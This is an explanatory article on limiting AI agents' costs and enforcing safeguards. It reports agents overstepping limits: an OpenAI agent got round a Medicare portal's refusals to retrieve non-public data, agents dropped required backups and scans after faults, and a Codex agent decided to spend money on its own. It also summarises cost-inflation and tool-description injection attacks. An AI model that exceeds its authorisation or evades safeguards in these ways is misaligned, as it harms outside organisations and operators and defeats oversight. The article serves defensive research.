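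Removing a shared key can also interrupt legitimate work. At Improvado, 161 scripts used the same key, so any of them could have spent the whole balance, and the company struggled to work out which one had. An operator should first find out what depends on the key, then give each task its own key and cap. The operator should also remove unused keys. Improvado cites the security company GitGuardian, which found that more than 64% of the leaked credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

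Improvado sells software for controlling agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its account and dev112's each describe a single incident, as told by the people who paid for it, so they can't show how often agents do this. But together they are a good reason not to rely on a better-worded prompt.

### What agents do when a protection fails

In both cases, an obstacle led the agent to find another route. An agent can also do this when an approved service fails, and the replacement it finds may work but lack the protections that made the original acceptable.

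Ma and colleagues tested this by making safeguards fail. They gave seven models twelve kinds of task that involved changing files, uploading documents or querying databases. Each task had a required safeguard, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it. They did 756 runs under three conditions: no faults, random faults, and faults aimed at the service that provided the safeguard. Nobody told the agents to skip a safeguard or altered their instructions.

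| Condition | Lost a protection after a fault | Lost a protection at any point |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | – | 33.5% |
| Random faults | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| Faults aimed at the safeguard | 16.5% | 49.4% |

Targeted faults clearly made agents more likely to lose a protection, but a third of the runs lost one even when nothing was broken. The models also differed greatly. With targeted faults, GPT-4.1 mini worked without protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs, while DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the averages may overstate the problem for current models.

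Better error messages did not reliably solve the problem. In a follow-up with four models, agents planned unprotected operations in 68 runs after a verification tool had correctly reported that the safeguard was missing. Some models also lost protection more often when the safeguard could fail more times. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection after a fault in 7 of 36 runs when the safeguard failed once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus did not show this pattern.

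The researchers then tested enforcement in a separate set of 864 runs. A third of the runs had no defence. In another third, the host blocked any operation whose safeguard was missing. In the rest, the host also reported which requirements were outstanding and how the agent could meet them. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the undefended runs. A correctly built block should prevent such losses, so the number of tasks the agents still finished is the more useful result.

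When the safeguard failed, GPT-4o mini completed 26% of its tasks with blocking alone and 64% with guidance. DeepSeek Flash rose from 78% to 100%, though Qwen Plus improved less. The same alternative tools were available in every version, so the blocked agents often had a safe way to finish and didn't use it. A host's refusal should therefore include what the agent may do next.

The experiment shows that these agents drop safeguards when something fails. Because they chose from a fixed set of tools, it doesn't show how often they would search the internet for an unvetted endpoint.

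### A safe fallback order

When an approved service fails, the agent should retry it within limits, then use a vetted substitute, then stop and ask.

For a temporary fault, the host might allow three retries, after waits of 5, 30 and 120 seconds, or just over two and a half minutes in total. An exhausted quota or a refusal of access won't change in that time, so the host should go straight to the next step.

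A substitute service should come from a list that the operator has already approved for the same kind of data. The host should reserve enough money to cover the substitute's price, which may be higher. Any condition attached to the original task still applies. For example, if the agent had to scan a document before sending it to the first service, it also has to scan the document before sending it to the substitute.

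One vetted substitute can prevent most stoppages. If a service and its substitute are each unavailable 2% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down only 0.04% of the time. Over 1,000 runs, the agent would have to stop less than once on average, rather than 20 times. The benefit is smaller if both services rely on the same cloud provider, because one outage could disable them together.

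If no approved service works, the agent should stop, as it would at its spending cap, and tell a person which service it proposes instead and at what price. In the forum discussion of the Codex case, one participant suggested that the user approve a fixed amount for the task. dev112 agreed, expecting people to soon click through a simple confirmation without reading it.

Waiting for an answer can set work back. The Codex session's limit would not reset for about six days, and a developer with a deadline might well have paid $453 to avoid the delay. dev112 objected to having no say: "I don't mind an agent spending money; I mind it deciding to."

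### The Medicare portal breach

A refusal from an outside organisation should end the attempt, even if the agent can see another way in. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to research medical spending. It was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

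The task gave the agent a reason to look up statistics but did not authorise it to break into the Medicare web portal. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". Australian ministers said the portal had refused some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

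A list of approved domains might not have prevented this, because researchers legitimately use the portal for public statistics. The agent got in by misusing the portal's public reporting interface. For such a source, the host should permit only the requests the task needs, such as downloading published tables, and end the attempt when the site refuses access. A spending cap would not have helped, because the harm fell on another organisation.

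The operator also can't count on the other organisation to notice. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but didn't notify the Australian government until September 10. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer later agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without that notice. Operators whose agents use outside systems should therefore review refused requests promptly, especially when an agent follows a refusal with different requests to the same site.

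### The cost of a model that checks each call

Comparing an address with a list takes almost no time and uses no tokens. Some rules, such as a ban on sending anything a customer would consider private, are harder to express as a list. For these, a language model can review each call before the host carries it out.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of this on simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks. It compared an agent that called tools directly with two designs in which the same model also planned each step and reviewed each proposed action. In one of these designs, the reviewer also had the company's rules. If the reviewer rejected an action, the agent could revise it. The experiment used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs.

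The reviewed designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. At that rate, a run that normally costs $2.00 would cost $4.00 to $5.60. The reviewer intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but the agents rarely found a permitted way to finish. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation.

Overall success barely changed, because most successful runs still broke a rule. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 21.2% of runs without a reviewer and 21.5% with a reviewer that had the rules. Only 0.6% of the reviewed runs both succeeded and followed the rules.

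The most common violation was using made-up identifiers. In one run without a reviewer, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. Invented details appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. That is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94% unless the reviewer missed many violations that the later audit counted. Sah and colleagues recommend having a program check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result. This exact check also costs less than using another model to review them.

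Larger models may recover better after a refusal, so the low success rates may not apply to current agents. The extra cost is harder to avoid because a reviewing model has to read at least part of the history before each decision.

### Limits based on estimated risk

Another approach uses a model once, before the run, and enforces its decisions with ordinary code. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as a permitted email recipient or a maximum payment. It also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks, which determines the permitted tools and the expected amount of activity.

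A program then checks every tool call. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the permitted set. It also counts tool calls, tokens, and actions that change data or contact a third party. By default, the threshold for each count is the level that 95% of past runs stayed below. If a run exceeds a threshold, the program holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider.

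Du and colleagues tested RATION mainly against hidden instructions in web pages, files and other outside content. The table shows results on DTap, the hardest of their four benchmarks. Tool Filter is an existing defence that restricts which tools the agent can use.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 65.7% | 80.7% |
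| Tool Filter | 11.2% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% |

Tool Filter stopped more attacks, but its agents completed far fewer tasks. An allowlist can have the same effect if the operator approves too few services for the work. RATION preserved nearly all of the agents' usefulness, although about one in six attacks still succeeded. In DTap's telecom tasks, it used 33% more tokens than an undefended agent, a much smaller increase than from having a model review every call.

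RATION also reduced unsafe reactions to ordinary errors. When a requested web page didn't exist, undefended agents did something unsafe, such as trying addresses the user had not requested, in 83% of runs, compared with none of the runs with RATION. However, the reported percentages could come from as few as 12 runs, and no unsafe runs out of 12 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 22%.

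The activity thresholds can't replace a spending cap, because RATION raises the threshold by half each time it prompts the agent to reconsider. A threshold of 17,000 tokens would exceed 57,000 after three interventions, and an agent that kept going could raise it indefinitely. RATION also permits every available tool when a request matches no known category. An operator should keep the approved list and the cap as outer limits and use estimated risk only to restrict the agent further.

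Attackers who know how RATION works can succeed against it more often. In DTap's telecom tasks, a search for effective attacks raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 15.7%. The successful attacks mostly exploited tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the researchers restored trusted copies of the descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%. An operator who saved each tool's description during vetting already has these copies.

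## When an approved tool inflates the bill

The approved list lets through every call to the services on it. If one of those services is dishonest, or an attacker takes it over after vetting, its replies can run up the operator's bill. A reply only has to be long, fit the expected format and look useful. It then stays in the agent's history, so the operator pays for it again each time the agent calls the model.

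In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues note that the attacker needs to control only what one approved tool returns. The attack requires no password, no access to the victim's machine and no influence over the model or its provider. The checks in the previous section don't block the attack, because the tool's address is on the approved list and the task may still succeed.

An attacker can raise the cost by lengthening the tool's replies, by making another call seem necessary, or by getting the model to write more. The effects of longer replies and extra calls multiply each other. The table shows the input cost of a run with a 2,000-token starting prompt, at $3 per million tokens and without caching.

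| Average reply | 20 calls | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tokens | $0.98 | $3.75 |
| 15,000 tokens | $8.67 | $35.34 |

Making replies ten times as long and doubling the number of calls raises the cost 36-fold. If only the first of the 20 replies grew, from 1,500 to 50,000 tokens, the operator would pay for the extra text 19 times, adding $2.76 to a 98-cent run.

### Denial of wallet

The academic study of such attacks began with cloud services. In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) examined serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a customer's functions on demand and bills for the time each one takes. They defined denial of wallet as deliberately and continually triggering these functions on a large scale until the bills exhaust the victim's money. An ordinary denial-of-service attack overwhelms the victim's machines with requests. A serverless platform adds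 capacity to handle the requests, so the service stays up and its owner pays for the fake traffic.

The phrase was already in use, including in an OWASP report on serverless risks, but nobody had publicly recorded an attack, so Kelly and colleagues reasoned from known denial-of-service methods and simulated the costs. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) adds that the attacks are hard to notice with conventional monitoring because they often leave performance unaffected.

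An attacker targeting a cloud function has to send the requests, but a victim's agent sends them itself, and the attacker only has to supply replies. A seller who charges per call could profit directly, while other attackers would need a different motive, such as sabotage. Kelly and colleagues imagine a company secretly inflating a startup's usage so that the startup borrows against growth that later disappears.

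They also warn that time limits and throttling can turn the attack back into denial of service. A spending cap can have the same effect on an agent, because it stops the task along with the spending.

### What the large ratios measure

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions, some with attacks and some without, on models from six families. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times that of the first call. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal one.

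The ratio makes the loss sound much larger than it is because it divides a whole session by one very short call, in which the user's message was only 2 to 10 tokens long. The ratio can also be high without an attacker, as in the hundred-call run in the first section, where it was 3,812. Dividing the highest attack cost by the highest normal cost gives 136, which is closer to what an operator would want to know.

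Even that figure partly reflects the number of calls. In a separate test where every session had four tool calls, attacked sessions cost between 12% less and 31% more than normal ones. Most of the added cost therefore seems to come from making the agent call tools more times.

Two other studies report smaller ratios, but they measure different things.

| Study | Highest ratio | Quantity measured | Compared with |
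|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | All input in a session | Input of that session's first call |
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens* | 658 | Output per request with a malicious tool | Output per request with the honest version |
| Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents* | 142 | All input and output with malicious tools available | All input and output without them |

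Zhou and colleagues obtained their highest ratio with Mistral Large, whose average output rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens per request. At $15 per million output tokens, the cost per request rises from about a tenth of a cent to 86 cents. The agent usually still answered correctly, so checking its answers would have missed most of the attacks. Safety monitors that reviewed the agent's behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The attacks also roughly halved the speed of other jobs on the same hardware, which matters to operators who run their own models. However, the experiments used a simulator and tasks that needed only one tool.

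Lee and colleagues tested a coding agent on seven programming problems. With malicious tools available, MiniMax-M2's average use per problem rose from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million. GLM-4.6's use rose by a smaller factor, 101, but reached 33.8 million tokens. At a flat $3 per million tokens, that would cost about $101 per problem, compared with $19.50 for MiniMax-M2. The agent could take up to 1,000 turns in a session, so an ordinary spending cap would have ended many of the loops much earlier.

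Lee and colleagues also tried suppressing words that tend to prolong a model's reasoning. This did not reliably prevent the loops, because most of the cost came from additional calls.

Many of the models in these three studies date from 2024 or 2025, but newer ones are still vulnerable. In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) rewrote the skills that coding agents use. For each of 50 tasks, they tried about 20 malicious versions of the skill and reported the most expensive. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, these versions used 6.0 times the normal number of tokens on average and 26.4 times at most. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the average was 10.1 times and the maximum was 75.9.

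On one simple task, GPT-5.5's cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41. Across all 50 tasks, it rose from $133 to $464, a factor of 3.5. A typical malicious skill would probably raise costs less, since these figures include only the worst version for each task. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Clawdrain* (2026) reports a six- to sevenfold increase in a more realistic setting, an OpenClaw deployment using a real API. A factor of five to ten is therefore a more useful starting point for a budget than 14,293, though an agent without limits could exceed that range.

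### Four limits in the host

The host receives each reply before the model does, so it can decide whether to forward the reply and pay for another call. Zhang and colleagues propose four limits for the host to apply at this point. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the table shows the moderate one.

| Limit on | The host stops the run if |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | Input exceeds 20,000 tokens in one call or 50,000 in the session |
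| Growth between calls | The prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the first prompt |
| Repeated tool use | The agent exceeds 5 tool-using turns in a row, 3 calls in one turn or 15 calls in total |
| Total cost | The session has cost more than $0.10 |

With a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens, the growth limit is 6,000 tokens. A 15,000-token reply would exceed it immediately, while a 1,500-token reply never would. The 20,000-token limit on prompt size separates the two cases less well, because an honest agent receiving 1,500-token replies would also pass it at its 14th call.

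The researchers replayed 41 recorded multi-turn attacks, and the limits stopped all of them at each of the three settings. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed seven test cases, including some in which the attacker knew the limits. The limits stopped all seven, and none cost more than 10.5 cents. Of 25 live attack sessions, the host stopped 23 before the next call, and the provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two.

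The growth limit was the most important one. Without it, the other limits still stopped the attacks, but usually later. The cost of the simplest attack rose from 2.2 cents to 15.1 cents, exceeding the 10-cent limit because the host didn't reserve money before each call.

The growth limit wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 normal runs, but these runs averaged about three turns. In longer work, the limit of five consecutive tool-using turns stopped all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then made this limit depend on abnormal growth in the prompt. The revised limit stopped none of the 60 and still contained all 41 attacks, although the $0.10 cost limit stopped seven workflows.

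When one of these limits ends a run, the host should record how much text each tool contributed to the prompt. If one tool's replies are much longer than they were during vetting, the operator should suspend its approval and switch to a vetted substitute.

Few public MCP projects include such limits. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 repositories containing MCP servers or the code that connects them to hosts, and found signs of at least one of the four kinds of limit in only 71 (1.9%). Only four repositories had more than one kind, and none had them all. The scan looked for patterns in the code, but manual checks of a sample supported its classifications.

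This result means an operator shouldn't expect a server to supply the limits, and someone running a malicious server would have no reason to include them. It doesn't show that 98% of agents are unprotected, because the scan looked mostly at servers and the limits belong mainly in the host.

### Replacing old replies with summaries

A host could avoid paying for old replies by deleting them, but the agent may need what they contain. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks in which each step returned a different record that the agent needed for its answer. They ran every task with models from two providers under three rules: keep all replies in full, delete all but the newest, or replace the older ones with short summaries.

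When the host deleted old replies, the agent solved only 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider. With summaries, it solved 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as with the full history.

In a second set of 12 tasks, each reply repeated the important facts and added material the agent didn't need. Keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarizing it. The amounts were tiny, around a hundredth of a cent per task, because the sessions were short. The saving would be larger in a longer session.

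The host wrote the summaries with fixed rules and made no extra model call. This keeps them cheap and prevents a malicious reply from causing a second model to preserve the padding. However, fixed rules work only if the developer knows in advance which facts to keep. That is realistic for an order record with a number, a date and a status, but much harder for legal documents, where a detail from the third document may become important only after the agent reads the tenth.

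Summaries also leave the newest reply untouched, so the operator still pays for a very long reply at least once. Before a reply reaches the model, the host should enforce the maximum size set during vetting.

### The cost of a fixed cap

To defend against malicious skills, Zheng and Chen tested limiting output to twice the normal amount for each task. The limit reduced average total token use to between 1.24 and 1.39 times normal. But the agents completed only 48% to 68% of the tasks, compared with 80% to 92% under the same kinds of attack without the limit.

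A looser cap interrupts less work but lets an attacker add more to the bill. If a normal run costs $0.40 and the cap is $2.00 per run, an attacker can raise the cost almost fivefold without triggering the cap. Over 1,000 runs, that would add nearly $1,600. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack adapted to caps on tokens and tool calls by using as much of the allowance as it could.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a cap that rises as the agent makes progress. Each of 24 legitimate workflows had ten milestones. The agent began with $0.10, and the host raised the limit to $0.13 after seven verified milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, which left money for the final answer. They also ran the same workflows with a fixed $0.10 cap, and turned off the other three limits in both versions.

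| Result | Fixed $0.10 cap | Cap raised on verified progress |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the cap before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Failed because of a tool fault | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost per workflow | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The flexible cap cost about 32 cents more in total, but nine more workflows finished, so each additional one cost less than 4 cents. The cost per completed workflow was also lower, at about 12 cents compared with 18.

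The experiment did not test a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have let just as many workflows finish. Verification is useful mainly because it withholds the extra money from a run that is making no progress. With verification, an attack that blocked every milestone could spend only about $0.10, while a fixed cap would let it spend the full $0.16. The experiment included no attacks, so it did not test this advantage directly.

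Caching also affected the result. Under the fixed cap, 4 of 12 workflows ran to completion when that version was tested first, and 9 of 12 did when it was tested second and could reuse text already in the provider's cache. Under the flexible cap, 11 of 12 ran to completion in either position. The gap between the two caps may therefore depend on how much of the prompt the provider has already cached.

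### Who verifies progress

The host has to verify the milestones because the model may be mistaken and a malicious tool could report false progress to release more money. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the host compared the agent's work with exact answers prepared in advance. A real operator rarely has such answers, but may have a business record to check the work against.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such records. Before a run, the host divides the task into fixed steps and gives each one a condition for completion. For example, a refund task might require the agent to find an order, issue the refund and notify the customer. After the second step, the host would check the company's payment system for the refund and release the money for the notification only if it found it there.

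Each step receives its ordinary budget once, so an agent cannot get a new one by retrying or renaming the step. If that budget runs out or a tool keeps failing, the host can draw on a separate recovery fund. All steps share this fund, and neither the agent nor the host can refill it during the run. Under attack, the agents completed 21% to 31% of their tasks without the fund and 55% to 64% with it.

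Chen and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks and compared it with an agent that followed the same steps without these controls. The table gives the results with Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Reduction | Tasks completed without / with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool reply | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower with controls |
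| Padding in several replies | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% / 43% |
| Repeated tool errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% / 48% |

The controls were most useful against a single huge reply. Against padding spread over several replies, they saved tokens but caused so many tasks to fail that the average number of tokens used per successful task rose slightly, from about 482,000 to 495,000. Without an attack, they made little difference to token use or overall success, so an operator would lose little by keeping them on.

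### When nobody can check the progress

If the host can't confirm that a step is complete, Chen and colleagues' system keeps the next step's money locked. The system may try to recover using the shared fund, but the run ends when that fund or the permitted number of attempts runs out. An honest agent that has done the work can therefore lose its budget because a database is unavailable.

The system also prevents the agent from repeating an action until the host determines whether the first attempt took effect. If the payment service stops responding just after the agent requests a refund, a second request could pay the customer twice.

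For some tasks, no reliable record exists. A host can count the sources in a market report, but it can't easily tell whether the latest ten improved it. If the host released money for each new source, the agent could get a larger budget by adding irrelevant ones, which a malicious search tool could supply.

Such a task needs a fixed cap, with a person reviewing the draft before approving more money. The operator can still automate checks on parts of the work, such as whether a program passes tests that neither the agent nor its tools can alter. A file's existence is weaker evidence, because an agent can create an empty one.
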